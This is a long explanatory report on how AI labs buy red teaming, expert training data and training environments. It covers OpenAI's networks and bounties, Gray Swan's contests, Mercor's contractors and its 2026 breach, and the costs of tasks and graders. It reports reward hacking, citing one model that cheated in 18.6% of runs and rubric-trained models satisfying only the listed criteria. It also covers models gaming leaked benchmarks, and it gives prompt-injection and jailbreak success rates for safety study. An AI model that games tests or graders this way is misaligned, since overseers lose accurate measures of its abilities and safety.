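OpenAI's Red Teaming Network paid members for their time rather than for successful attacks. In its 2023 call for members, OpenAI asked for specialists in about 30 fields, including chemistry, child safety, law and linguistics. It wanted people with proven expertise and no conflicts of interest, drawn from a range of countries and languages, but it didn't require experience with AI. Members could work as little as five to ten hours a year, and OpenAI chose whom to call for each project.

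A chemist who spent ten paid hours on a model and found nothing dangerous would still earn her fee, and OpenAI would learn that a competent person had searched without success. She could also spend those hours on a failure that was rare or hard to demonstrate. But OpenAI chose both the people and the projects, so it was less likely to assign an expert to a danger that nobody at the company had thought of. An open contest can draw talent from anywhere. The best performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*.

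Network members worked under NDAs, and OpenAI warned them that projects might stay confidential indefinitely. They could still publish their other research. OpenAI published many of the network's findings itself, in blog posts and in system cards, the documents it releases alongside its models, so the public got OpenAI's account of what the experts had found. OpenAI described the network as a complement to outside audits, not a replacement.

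Applications closed on December 1, 2023. OpenAI said at the time that it might reopen them "in the near future", but in November 2026 it still listed them as closed.

The contract terms that OpenAI released in 2025 apply to outside assessors rather than the red-team network, and they are somewhat looser than the network's terms. Assessors may use their work for non-commercial research with OpenAI's approval, and one of the excerpts OpenAI released ends confidentiality after two years for everything except trade secrets. Several assessors, including METR and Apollo Research, have published their own reports after OpenAI reviewed them. OpenAI says that red teaming, unlike these assessments, is meant partly to supply data for building new evaluations. A red teamer's attacks may therefore become part of a test that OpenAI runs on later models.

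### Prizes for experts, contracts for contestants

Since 2025 the two approaches have grown more alike. OpenAI now offers vetted specialists prizes for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program*, which opened for applications in August 2025, offered $25,000 to the first person to find one prompt that made the model answer all ten questions in a set about biological and chemical dangers, and $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered using several prompts. The April 2026 version, for GPT-5.5, had five questions and the same top prize.

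In July 2026 OpenAI turned the bounty into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000. It gave no reason for the increase, though a higher reward would make sense if such jailbreaks had become harder to find. Ordinary security flaws can still earn more. In November OpenAI raised its maximum for an exceptional one to $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*).

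| Arrangement | Who can take part | What earns money | What participants can disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gray Swan's contest, 2025 | Anyone who registers | Mostly successful attacks | Their own attacks, from 30 days after the end |
| OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, 2023 | Specialists chosen by OpenAI | Time spent | Often nothing, for an indefinite period |
| OpenAI's outside assessors, 2025 | Organisations OpenAI works with | The work, whatever the result | Research that OpenAI has approved |
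| OpenAI's bio bounties, 2025–2026 | Vetted specialists | A successful jailbreak | Nothing covered by the NDA, which in April 2026 included all prompts and findings |

The bio bounties combine the least favourable terms for participants. Specialists work without guaranteed pay, as in a contest, and under an NDA, as in the network. A biologist who tries for a month and fails gets neither money nor a publication. An unclaimed prize is good evidence of strong safeguards only if capable people seriously tried to win it, and outsiders never learn how hard participants tried.

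Gray Swan has moved in the opposite direction, adding private contests to its public ones. According to Kahn, the private contests sometimes use models without safeguards, and participants are vetted and sign NDAs. Every model in the public contests has its safeguards on. Gray Swan invites the best public contestants to do paid testing, so the public contests also help it recruit for a closed network.

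The public contests have continued to grow. In October 2026 Gray Swan launched one with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. It focused on indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that an agent reads while working. In 2025 such attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made directly in the chat. In a later contest, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and NIST, the US standards agency, reports that at least one attack succeeded against every model.

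Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. In 2024, attackers usually broke chatbots from OpenAI and Anthropic within about a day, but today's agents take more technical skill to attack. Yet a contest in November 2026 drew 4,508 entrants, more than twice as many as in 2025, according to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Only 1,179 of them, or 26%, succeeded even once. The larger turnout is compatible with Fredrikson's claim, since a contest can attract more people while fewer of them find anything new. A lab can better judge the strength of a test by how many entrants succeed than by how many take part.

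In that contest, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against the most resistant model and 11.4% against the weakest. Even at the lower rate, a patient attacker would succeed.

### A host with other business

Gray Swan sells services to labs whose models it ranks. Its public tracker has reports on 78 models, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all use the company to test models before release. Gray Swan's sales page, *The Evaluation Frontier Labs Trust Before They Ship*, advertises private red teaming, comparisons with rival models, and findings that a lab can cite when it releases a model. The company also sells safety training for open-weight models and security software for businesses that use AI. In August 2024, OpenAI announced that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, had joined OpenAI's board.

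These roles give Gray Swan conflicting incentives. Like Surge, it has a reason not to embarrass a large customer in its rankings, but alarming results about AI models in general help it sell protection against attacks.

Gray Swan publishes an independence policy with its tracker and describes its evaluations as independent. For the 2025 contest, it cited the government judges as a guarantee against bias towards any model. In an earlier statement about SB-1047, a proposed California AI safety law, it said it was not and would not become a compliance auditor. Its sales page now offers documentation that "satisfies regulators and auditors", which brings the company closer to auditing, though supplying documentation is not the same as doing the audit.

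Hiding the models' names stops contestants from favouring a lab, but Gray Swan knows the names. The government judges covered the 2025 contest, whereas Gray Swan's own researchers write and run the tracker's benchmarks. Still, its published results do not appear to favour sponsors. Google DeepMind helped fund the 2025 contest, in which, according to the paper, a single attack worked on 58% of the goals against one of Google's models. Google DeepMind also helped fund the October 2026 contest. Weeks later, Gray Swan reported on the tracker that Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen had cheated in 18.6% of runs in a test of reward hacking, compared with 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. In December 2026, Gray Swan added a result for a version of another company's model that carries Gray Swan's Cygnet brand, which gives Gray Swan a more direct interest in that ranking.

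In 2025 Gray Swan assured contestants that it did not train its defences on their attacks. It now sells labs an automated attacker trained on strategies from its contests, and Gray Swan's *Research-First AI Security* says the contest platform "powers everything we do". This doesn't break the 2025 assurance, which covered only defences. But people who entered to help labs secure their models, most of them unpaid, may also have helped build a product that Gray Swan sells to those labs.

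## Mercor: hired experts, unnamed clients and a data breach

Mercor recruits professionals, including doctors, lawyers and screenwriters, and sells AI labs the training data they produce. Its customers have included OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. Unlike members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network, freelancers who work for a lab through Mercor often do not know which company it is.

Brendan Foody, Adarsh Hiremath and Surya Midha founded Mercor in 2023, when all three were 19. It began as a jobs platform that used AI interviews to match overseas engineers with technology companies, then switched to supplying people who could produce training data because so many AI developers asked for them. By October 2025 it was valued at $10 billion. In the spring of 2026 hackers broke into its systems and may have obtained secrets belonging to several competing labs.

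### From an advert to a cancelled project

Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 data workers for *You Could Be Next*, a feature in The Verge and New York Magazine. Most asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation. One, whom he calls Katya, had struggled as a freelance journalist and moved into content marketing, then found that AI had automated much of the work.

She saw a LinkedIn post from a recruiter called Crossing Hurdles offering copywriting jobs from $45 an hour. The link led to Mercor, where the first step was an on-camera interview with an AI named Melvin. She suspected a scam and closed the page. A few weeks later, still unemployed, she received an invitation to apply and went through with the interview. Melvin's questions were specific to her CV. Mercor offered her a job a few weeks after that. She had to sign a contract, submit to a background check and install monitoring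 software on her computer.

Mercor then added her to the project's Slack channel, where hundreds of people were already working. They wrote prompts that someone might give a chatbot, the ideal answer to each, and the criteria that made it ideal. Each task took several hours. Managers called the customer "the client", and nobody told Katya whose model she was training or what the project was for. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was very good. Mercor paused the project two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been counting on the money to rent an apartment.

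The next offer arrived at 6:30 on a Sunday evening, with an introductory call 45 minutes later. This time she rated conversations between chatbots and what seemed to be real users, many of them practising English. Tasks came in bursts, and everyone rushed to claim them before they ran out. Her third project was much like the first but paid $8 an hour less, and she also had to write requests that the model would get wrong, in the same amount of time.

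People in the industry told Dzieza that the interruptions come from the way labs buy data. A lab might find that its model is weak at chemistry and pay a vendor to find chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, then stop work while the lab checks how it affects the model. The lab may then want slightly different data that takes longer to make. The vendor has already estimated the cost, so it cuts pay or pushes people to work faster. The lab may also decide it has enough data or switch to another vendor.

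Mercor's spokeswoman, Heidi Hagberg, said that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time, and that many complaints came from people who expected something like a full-time job. But on at least one project, for Meta, workers had heard that the job would last until the end of the year, and Mercor closed it in early November. Other platforms behave similarly. In an essay excerpted by Longreads, the screenwriter Ruth Fowler describes being hired and fired on seven projects across four platforms between February and April 2026.

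### Paid by the second

The monitoring software, Insightful, recorded what freelancers did on their computers and timed their work to the second. Mercor could deduct time that the software classed as unproductive. If a few minutes passed without typing, a message appeared asking whether the person had been working.

Chris, a television producer who had lost a regular job to ChatGPT, told Dzieza that colleagues sometimes admitted in the chat that they had exceeded the target time on a hard task, and were gone the next day. He began turning off Insightful while he read instructions. When he ran over the target, he stopped the clock and finished the task without pay.

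Data companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and to catch cheating. But for people in Chris's position, it records less time than they actually work. A manager reading the records will conclude that the target was realistic and may lower it again. Nearly every Mercor worker Dzieza spoke to said demands rose, deadlines shrank and pay fell as projects went on.

### What Mercor pays, and to how many

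Mercor says about 30,000 people work on its platform each week. It also told Fortune (2026) that it hired 30,000 contractors in 2025, 80% of them in the United States. Some work ten hours a week and others 40 or more, and their pay varies by a factor of ten or more.

| Work | Hourly pay |
|---|---|
| Industry experts, as described by Foody in October 2025 | Up to $200 |
| Mercor adverts in November 2025, for jobs such as medical secretary and film director | $20 to $185 |
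| Copywriting, in the advert that Katya saw | From $45 |
| Tagging Instagram videos for Meta, 2025 | $21, later $16 |

The advertised range comes from Slashdot's *A New White-Collar Gig Economy*, a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. It also gives Surge AI's top rate as $1,000 an hour, for start-up chief executives and venture capital partners. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys in October 2026, though that may not be Mercor's own rate.

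The Meta job in the last row of the table closed early. About 5,000 people had been labelling the contents of Instagram clips. Mercor blamed "scope changes", removed them from the chat and invited them by email to a new project called Nova. Nova was the same job for 24% less pay, with no team leaders to answer questions and no way for workers to message one another. The new rate was below the minimum wage in California and some other states. A supervisor wrote that Mercor would not actively hire in those states, but that people already on the project could continue at $16 if they liked.

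Foody presents Mercor as a company that competes by treating talented people well. In *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share*, Zeff (2025) reports his statement that Mercor pays out more than $1.5 million a day and is still profitable, because labs pay even more for the data. Spread over 30,000 people, that is $250 to $350 each per week, depending on whether Mercor pays out five or seven days a week. The average person on the platform therefore earns a part-time income, whatever the top rate is.

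Mercor's revenue was then about $500 million a year. If it pays out the $1.5 million only on working days, freelancers receive about $390 million a year, or 78% of revenue. If it paid that amount every day of the year, the total would exceed its revenue. Freelancers' 78% is a far larger share than Sama's labellers received of the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid for their work. But the main complaint about Mercor is that the income is unpredictable, and a high average share doesn't help someone whose project suddenly ends.

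### Mostly general training

None of the Mercor projects that Dzieza describes was clearly safety work. Katya's three projects were general training, intended to make a chatbot more useful, and so was the tagging of Instagram clips. Chordus, a Meta project run by Mercor, was also general training. It taught models to check their answers against several internet sources, which may prevent some harm by making answers more accurate but isn't a safety test.

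On her third project, Katya had to write requests that workers call stumpers. These look most like red teaming, because both involve searching for prompts that make the model fail. But stumpers expose a lack of ability, such as when the model botches a dashboard for managing a shop's stock, rather than the harmful behaviour that red teamers look for. Training on stumpers makes a model more capable but not necessarily safer.

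The clearest mixture of general training and safety work is at OpenAI. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026), published by 404 Media, uncovered a project in which hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT users' prompts, summarise what each user wants, and rate several possible replies. Most of this is general training, since raters reward helpful, accurate and suitably warm replies under the guidelines. But they also mark down flattery and replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as human-like. Excessive flattery is a safety problem, and several lawsuits blame an overly agreeable version of ChatGPT for contributing to suicides. Raters must also escalate conversations that raise possible safety concerns. It is unclear whether Mercor supplied any of the raters.

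According to one lawsuit, a freelancer accepted a Mercor project without knowing what it involved, and then found that he had to record himself reading sexually explicit scripts. This project's purpose is harder to guess, because such recordings, like Sama's labels, could help train a filter, but they could also help train a voice model to produce the same material.

The Mercor case is therefore weak evidence about the quality of safety tests, but better evidence about the conditions under which a lab would buy them. A lab that wanted doctors to write dangerous medical questions could order them from Mercor under the same contracts and with the same reviewers.

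### How the work is checked

Labs want expert data largely because most professional work is hard to grade. Code can be tested by running it, but there is no comparable test for a legal letter or a marketing plan, so professionals write rubrics to grade them against.

Suppose a lawyer writes a prompt asking for a letter that ends a commercial lease. Her rubric might require the letter to give the correct notice period and cite the right clause. A grader then marks each criterion as met or unmet. Fortune describes Mercor's contractors doing this grading, though an AI model can score thousands of answers for much less than a team of lawyers would charge. Either grader depends on the lawyer's list. If her rubric has no criterion about the recipient, a letter to the wrong tenant can still get full marks. A model trained on many such rubrics may learn to satisfy the listed criteria and neglect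 everything else, which is a form of reward hacking.

Because so much depends on the rubrics, vendors have people check them. In Dzieza's account, some workers write rubrics and others grade them. Still others score chatbots' answers or write the "golden output", the ideal answer used for comparison. On Katya's first project, another group reviewed the finished tasks. Unconfirmed accounts of the material stolen in 2026 describe a further layer of review, in which AI models screen freelancers' submissions and people examine the doubtful ones.

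Reviewers also have to judge whether a human did the work. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, a second 404 Media investigation by Cox (2026), quotes from instructions for contractors who review other contractors' work for OpenAI. Reviewers may not use GPTZero or any other automatic detector, because such tools "are not reliable". Instead, they look for a pattern of signs, such as repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously quick work. They must not tell the suspected contractor which signs they noticed, since that would make AI use easier to hide next time. The reviewers themselves may not use AI, even to correct grammar or translate.

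These checks can miss someone who does the work by hand but badly on purpose. A contractor who has trained models for various AI companies told Cox they either chose answers at random or deliberately picked the worst one. A vendor can catch this by giving the same pair of answers to several people and looking for anyone who keeps disagreeing with the rest. That multiplies the cost of each judgement, and it works less well for expert tasks where honest specialists often disagree.

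### Dismissed for using AI

In September 2026 Cox reported that multiple contractors on OpenAI projects had lost their jobs for using AI. He spoke to three people who worked on such projects, two of them for Mercor. One said it happened "all the time" and that reviewers had caught many people in a group of thousands. Nobody has published a count. One contractor admitted using AI and showed Cox what they said was their termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work.

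Mercor explained on record that labs hire its experts for their judgement. It said that its contracts strictly prohibit using language models to complete projects, and that it removes anyone it confirms has broken this rule. The ban also makes sense for OpenAI, because a lab can generate AI answers itself for almost nothing and has no reason to pay an expert's hourly rate for them. Training repeatedly on AI-written text can also make models worse, an effect that researchers call model collapse. And if freelancers use one chatbot to grade another, errors that both models share will pass as correct.

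The workers complain mostly about the conditions that lead people to break the rule. The contractor who showed Cox the letter had wanted "a little boost" and took no joy in the work. A retail expert told Dzieza that she had to write requests for analytics dashboards that a model could not build, and that her target time for each task fell from eight hours to five, and then to three and a half. She switched off Insightful and asked Copilot and ChatGPT how to make her prompt harder. Then she had another chatbot check whether the result sounded like AI and, if so, make it sound more human.

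Her account explains why she cheated but does not excuse it. The customer was paying for a person's knowledge of where models fail, and she submitted a model's guess. But Mercor set the targets, and dismissing her would have left the next person with the same three and a half hours. The monitoring did not stop her because she could turn it off.

A wrongly accused freelancer has a stronger complaint. Suppose that 5% of 10,000 freelancers use AI, and that reviewers catch 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the honest ones. The reviewers would catch 400 AI users and wrongly accuse 190 other freelancers, so about a third of those accused would be innocent. These rates are invented, and Mercor says it acts only on confirmed cases, but it has not published how it confirms them or how often it is wrong. A freelancer who doesn't know which signs counted against her can hardly show that they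 are just how she writes. Mercor can reasonably keep the signs secret from freelancers who are still working, but an appeal to a second reviewer who had not seen the first verdict would not reveal them.

### The breach of March 2026

The attack on Mercor began with LiteLLM, a free software library that thousands of companies use to connect programs to AI services from providers such as OpenAI and Anthropic. TechInformed reports that attackers who had taken over a maintainer's account published two tampered versions of the library on March 24, 2026. LiteLLM said the attackers had probably got in through Trivy, a program it used to scan its code for security flaws.

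The malicious code collected passwords and access keys from the computers that installed it. Users download LiteLLM millions of times a day, so the code had time to spread widely in the few hours before its removal. Security researchers attribute the attack to a group called TeamPCP. On March 31, Mercor told its staff about a breach. It was the first victim of the campaign to come forward, according to SANS Internet Storm Center (2026), which tracks such attacks.

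Soon afterwards a group calling itself Lapsus$, the name of a well-known extortion gang, said it had Mercor's data and offered it for sale. *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the group published samples, which appeared to include internal chat messages, support tickets and two videos of contractors talking to Mercor's AI systems.

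| | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed by the attackers or reported without confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | The LiteLLM attack, which also hit thousands of other companies | No competing explanation |
| Culprit | Not stated | A group using the name Lapsus$ |
| Amount taken | Not stated | About 4 terabytes, including 939 gigabytes of source code, a database of over 200 gigabytes, and 3 terabytes of video and other files |
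| Labs' material | Not stated | Customers' datasets and details of their secret projects |

Mercor said it had acted quickly to contain the breach and had brought in outside investigators. It did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the hackers' claims, or immediately respond to similar ones from The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The attackers wanted to sell the data, which gave them a reason to exaggerate how much they had. The samples they published support their claim that they took data, but not the total amount they claimed.

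It is also unclear who wrote the posts. WIRED's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After Data Breach* (2026) quotes Allan Liska of the security firm Recorded Future, who found nothing linking them to the original Lapsus$. Many criminals now use that name, and WIRED considers TeamPCP or someone connected to it the more likely culprit. Researchers at the security firm Wiz think the two groups had begun working together.

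The most important question for AI testing is whether the thieves obtained the labs' material. Public accounts of the stolen files list rubrics, experts' preferences between pairs of answers, and benchmark questions with their reference answers. If those accounts are accurate, the files show in some detail what several labs consider a good answer. WIRED wrote in early April that it was unclear whether the material would help a competitor much.

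### What the labs did, and the lawsuits

Meta paused all its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to two of WIRED's sources. OpenAI kept its projects going while it investigated whether its training data had been exposed, and said the incident did not affect its users' data. Anthropic did not immediately reply to WIRED, but The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic also investigated. The breach evidently did not end OpenAI's dealings with Mercor, since Mercor was still answering questions about contractors on ChatGPT-related work in September.

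The freelancers on Meta's projects could not log hours during the pause, and Mercor looked for other projects for them. Nobody told them exactly why their work had stopped.

They may also have had personal data stolen. People go through video interviews and background checks to get work from Mercor, and the attackers claim to have a large database and a lot of video. The Next Web reports that by April 4 a class action over the breach covered more than 40,000 people. That is far more than work for Mercor in any one week, so it presumably includes people who had already left. Someone whose project lasted two days, like Katya's first, would have given Mercor as much personal information as someone who stayed for a year.

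Mercor also faces employment lawsuits. Dzieza counted three class actions in the six months to March 2026, all accusing it of misclassifying employees as independent contractors. The plaintiffs argue that Mercor exerts "extraordinary control" over people whose work exists only on its platform. Software times them to the second and docks their pay, which should help that argument under California's ABC test. The case over the explicit scripts, filed in December 2025, also alleges that the freelancer risked deactivation if he abandoned the project. All these suits were recent in spring 2026, and it is unclear how far any has progressed since.

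### One vendor for several rivals

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are competitors that guard their training methods closely, but all three sent work to Mercor, partly because many labs had stopped using Scale AI after Meta invested in it. Mercor, a three-year-old start-up, therefore held material from all three, and a single attack on it could expose their methods.

Labs that share a vendor can all lose data in a single break-in, even if sharing doesn't raise any one lab's risk. Suppose three labs each use a different vendor, and each vendor has a 5% chance of a serious break-in each year. If the break-ins are unrelated, the chance that all three labs lose data in the same year is one in 8,000. If the labs share one vendor with the same 5% risk, the chance is one in 20. The average number of affected labs is the same in both cases. In practice, a shared vendor is probably at greater risk too,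 because a thief gains more by breaking into it.

The March 2026 attack came through software that the labs' vendors might have had in common, so using separate vendors would not have fully protected the labs. Mercor was one of thousands of companies affected. Labs also tend to buy from several vendors at once, so each lab's data sits in more than one place.

If leaked benchmark questions and answers are for sale, a developer can train a model on them, even by accident, and the model will score well without having the ability the benchmark is meant to measure. A model trained on a leaked safety test could refuse the exact dangerous requests in the test but answer slightly different ones. The lab can replace the questions if it knows they leaked, but it depends on the vendor to tell it.

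Sharing a vendor may also lead several labs' models to miss the same problems. Redwood's classifier seems to have learned the habits of the particular people who attacked it. If three labs use the same freelancers, or freelancers trained by the same managers, their models may learn from the same habits. Nobody outside the labs can test this, because it would require comparing the labs' data.

Zeff reported that most of Mercor's revenue came from just a few labs in late 2025, so a pause by one customer can leave thousands of people without work.

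### What secrecy protects and what it hides

Some of the secrecy around Mercor has good reasons. A test is useful only while its questions stay out of training data, and a lab that has paid for thousands of expert rubrics doesn't want a competitor to get them free. Project codenames and unnamed clients make it harder for a freelancer to sell what she knows.

But Mercor's agreements cover much more than test questions. Freelancers who discover who the client is are not allowed to tell even their colleagues. One agreement let them describe their work only as providing expertise in some field "to improve models for a top AI lab". Dzieza found workers so afraid of breaching their contracts that they made up substitutes for project codenames in public forums, calling a project named Raven "Poe".

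Matthew McMullen, who has worked in the data industry since the mid-2010s, told Dzieza that this silence gives labs power over prices. Freelancers who can't prove what work they have done can't use it to ask for higher pay elsewhere, and they have trouble organising. Labs may not have designed the rules for that purpose.

Secrecy also prevents people from deciding whether they want to take part. A screenwriter might agree to train a chatbot that helps with homework but refuse to train one that writes television episodes, and she can't make that choice unless someone tells her what the chatbot is for. Similarly, if a lab announces that medical experts checked its model, an outside doctor can't find out who they were, how long they had for each answer, or how many consulted a chatbot without disclosing it.

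Mercor treats other companies' secrets differently. Foody told an audience in 2025 that labs need Mercor partly because firms such as Goldman Sachs don't want to hand over data that would let AI automate their business. Mercor therefore recruits people who used to work at such firms. Foody argues that the knowledge in an employee's head belongs to the employee. Mercor tells contractors not to upload documents from former employers, though Foody conceded to TechCrunch that at Mercor's scale "there are things that happen". By his reasoning, a freelancer who learned how a lab trains its models would own that knowledge too, but her contract with Mercor forbids her to share it.

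A vendor could keep the questions secret and still tell applicants what kind of material a project involves before they sign. It could also publish how many submissions its reviewers reject. Neither disclosure would help a competitor or spoil a test. Naming the client is harder because it can reveal what a lab is working on, but that information loses much of its value once the model is on sale.

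Mercor could at least give freelancers accurate reasons when their work stops. In November 2025 it cited "scope changes" when it closed the $21 job for Meta and reopened it at $16. Five months later, after Meta stopped work because of the breach, a project leader on Chordus told staff that Mercor was "currently reassessing the project scope".

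## Environments bought from start-ups, and the faults found in them

In July 2026 Mercor bought Deeptune, a New York start-up that builds imitation office software for AI models to practise in. Deeptune had copied hundreds of business applications in two years and was already selling to labs and to Mercor. In *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*, Riley (2026) reports that Mercor's experts write the tasks and the checks for whether a model has completed them, and Deeptune supplies the software in which the tasks run.

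Labs use most of the environments they buy to train models rather than to test them. Mistakes are more serious in training, where a faulty task can teach the model to cheat, than in testing, where it produces a wrong score.

### What a lab receives

An environment often arrives as a container, a package of software that runs the same way on any computer, together with its tasks and their graders. In a copy of Airbnb, the model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing in a city on certain dates, and the grader checks its answer. In a copy of Excel, it might have to build a table of revenue by region, which the grader compares with a reference solution. One copy of Excel can hold hundreds of tasks, but a programming environment often holds only one because setting up another project's code costs relatively little.

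These examples come from Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at environment start-ups and AI developers for the research group Epoch AI in early 2026. They quote their sources anonymously. Some of the 18 sell environments and benefit from making the market sound important, but buyers and sellers gave similar prices for tasks.

Labs use environments mainly for reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task many times, the grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The model learns whatever the grader rewards, including behaviour the task's author never intended. Imitation software lets the model fail thousands of times without placing a real order or deleting a real file. It also avoids the blocks that some real websites, including Amazon, place on most AI agents.

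### Who sells them

According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), more than 35 companies were selling environments by January 2026. Almost all were young, with fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. Some build copies of websites, while others, such as Mechanize, specialise in software engineering tasks.

Data firms such as Surge, Mercor and Turing have also moved into this market. They already manage thousands of freelancers, so they can staff a project faster than a lab can hire. Software companies are a third source of environments, because they know their own products best. Anthropic has worked with Benchling on biology software, and OpenAI with Shopify and Stripe on shopping. Barber and Denain think such partners probably help build environments or tasks, but the terms are not public.

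Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies and is often a new company's first customer. This may help it keep prices down by making suppliers compete. To manage so many suppliers, Anthropic requires most of them to build to its technical specifications. OpenAI seems to use fewer vendors but spend more on data overall. At Google DeepMind, individual research teams do much of the buying.

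Jennifer Li, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, said in TechCrunch's *Silicon Valley bets big on environments to train AI agents* (2025) that all the big labs build environments themselves but also look for outside suppliers because the work is complex. Her firm later led an investment round in Deeptune, so it has a financial interest in that demand. One founder told Barber and Denain that labs had recently moved substantially more of the work in-house. This lets labs avoid paying the vendor's profit margin and keep their training priorities secret, which matters more since the break-in at Mercor.

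Investors were still funding new suppliers in late 2026. In July, Bespoke Labs raised $40 million for environments that both train and test agents. *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* (Dina, 2026) lists insiders from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta among the company's backers. In October, Plato raised $16 million to build simulated jobs, from investors including Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman (Stanciuc, 2026, *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*). People with ties to the labs therefore have a financial interest in companies that may supply those labs or score their models.

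### What environments and tasks cost

| Purchase | Reported price in early 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copy of an ordinary website | About $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 |
| One task | Usually $200 to $2,000; rarely, $20,000 for complex software engineering |
| A contract | $300,000 to $500,000 in one researcher's experience; often $1 million or more per quarter, according to one founder |
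| Exclusive rights | Four to five times the non-exclusive price |

The figure for an ordinary website comes from Kourabi and Patel, and the others come from Barber and Denain's interviews. At $1,000 per task, a $400,000 contract would buy 400 tasks, or fewer if it also had to cover the software the tasks run in. Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought copies of hundreds of websites to develop its ChatGPT Agent, which would have cost several million dollars. A lab pays for each copy once and can reuse it for later models.

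Two founders independently said that an exclusive sale brings four to five times the ordinary price. A seller would need four or five customers at the ordinary price to earn as much from the same work, and most sellers have no more than three. An exclusive contract is therefore usually the better deal for a small company, which fits Kourabi and Patel's observation that most of them sell this way. It is unclear whether the price range of $200 to $2,000 per task is for exclusive or shared tasks.

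Labs can generate some programming tasks automatically from public code instead of buying them. The Chinese lab DeepSeek trained one model on 24,667 of these tasks. At $1,000 each, they would have cost almost $25 million.

Later reporting gives more detail on the size of the market than on the price of a task. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that suppliers in China were quoting 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (roughly $140 to $430) for one record of a real user's behaviour. A record of a complete piece of office work could sell for about 10,000 yuan ($1,400). These are recordings rather than tasks with graders, so the similarity to American task prices may be a coincidence. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes estimate that the six largest Chinese labs spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. That includes some spending on environments,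 for which there is no separate figure.

In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. The amount it spent is not public. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by Josh You of Epoch AI, puts the company's computing costs at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, so even $1 billion a year on environments would be small by comparison. A lab that spends far more on computing than on tasks has good reason to pay extra for tasks that work.

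### The same product trains and tests

A lab can use a copy of Salesforce with 200 tasks and a grader to train a model or to test one. It can also save the model's successful attempts and train another model to imitate them. An employee of one start-up estimated that requests for training outnumber requests for benchmarks by perhaps 10 to 20 times. Benchmarks would then make up between 5% and 9% of requests, and safety tests would be a fraction of those. This is one person's impression, but no better figure is public.

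Sellers often don't know how labs use their products. When Barber and Denain asked a founder how much customers used his company's environments for reinforcement learning versus collecting good examples, he thought the question would be hard to answer. A lab's plans can also change, so it may train a model on tasks it bought as a test a year earlier.

Selling the same tasks to two labs can spoil a test. Suppose one lab trains on 200 tasks that the other has set aside to compare its own model with its rival's. The first lab's model will probably score higher, even if it is worse at office work in general, and the second lab may never learn why. An exclusive contract prevents this but costs four or five times as much. It also doesn't stop a lab from training on its own test, or the vendor from writing very similar tasks for another customer.

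A model that has trained for weeks in a particular fake email system may behave well there without being any more careful with a real inbox. A safety test that uses the same system can therefore fail in the same way as one whose questions have leaked.

Some sellers may create such overlaps deliberately. Z Finance, a Chinese newsletter (2026), alleges that data companies in China sell practice packs drawn from the same source as well-known benchmarks, and reword benchmark questions so that labs can train on them. The newsletter relies largely on industry insiders, and it is hard to know how common the practice is. Sellers outside China face the same temptation. Mercor sells environments, tasks and graders for training, and runs APEX, a set of benchmarks that ranks the models of the labs it sells to. Even if Mercor keeps the two collections apart, the same pool of experts may write both, and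 a model trained on their work could have an advantage on the benchmarks they write.

### How builders check a task

Suppose an accountant writes a task in which a model must find and correct an error in a fictional company's books. Before the task is used, someone has to check that it can be solved, that it is suitably difficult, and that the grader rewards only genuine solutions.

In a blind solve, a second accountant who has not seen the answer works from the same instructions and files as the model. If she reaches the right answer, the task can be done and the instructions are sufficient. If she reaches a different one, somebody has made a mistake or the instructions can reasonably be read in two ways. Blind solving is expensive, though. Half a day of her time at $100 an hour would cost $400, or 40% of the price of a $1,000 task.

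The builder then has a model attempt the task many times, often 64 or 128, and records how often it succeeds. Common training methods compare good attempts at a task with bad ones, so the model learns nothing if every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. Several of the people Barber and Denain consulted wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. One described discarding a task once the rate reached about 70%, since by then a harder task would teach the model more.

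A task that the model never solves may still be sound. If a model solves a task 2% of the time, it has a 0.98^64, or about 27%, chance of failing 64 times in a row. A builder who threw out every task without a success in 64 attempts would therefore lose more than a quarter of the sound tasks at this level of difficulty. Making 128 attempts reduces the loss to about 8% but takes twice as much computing. A successful blind solve would show that the task is sound without any more attempts.

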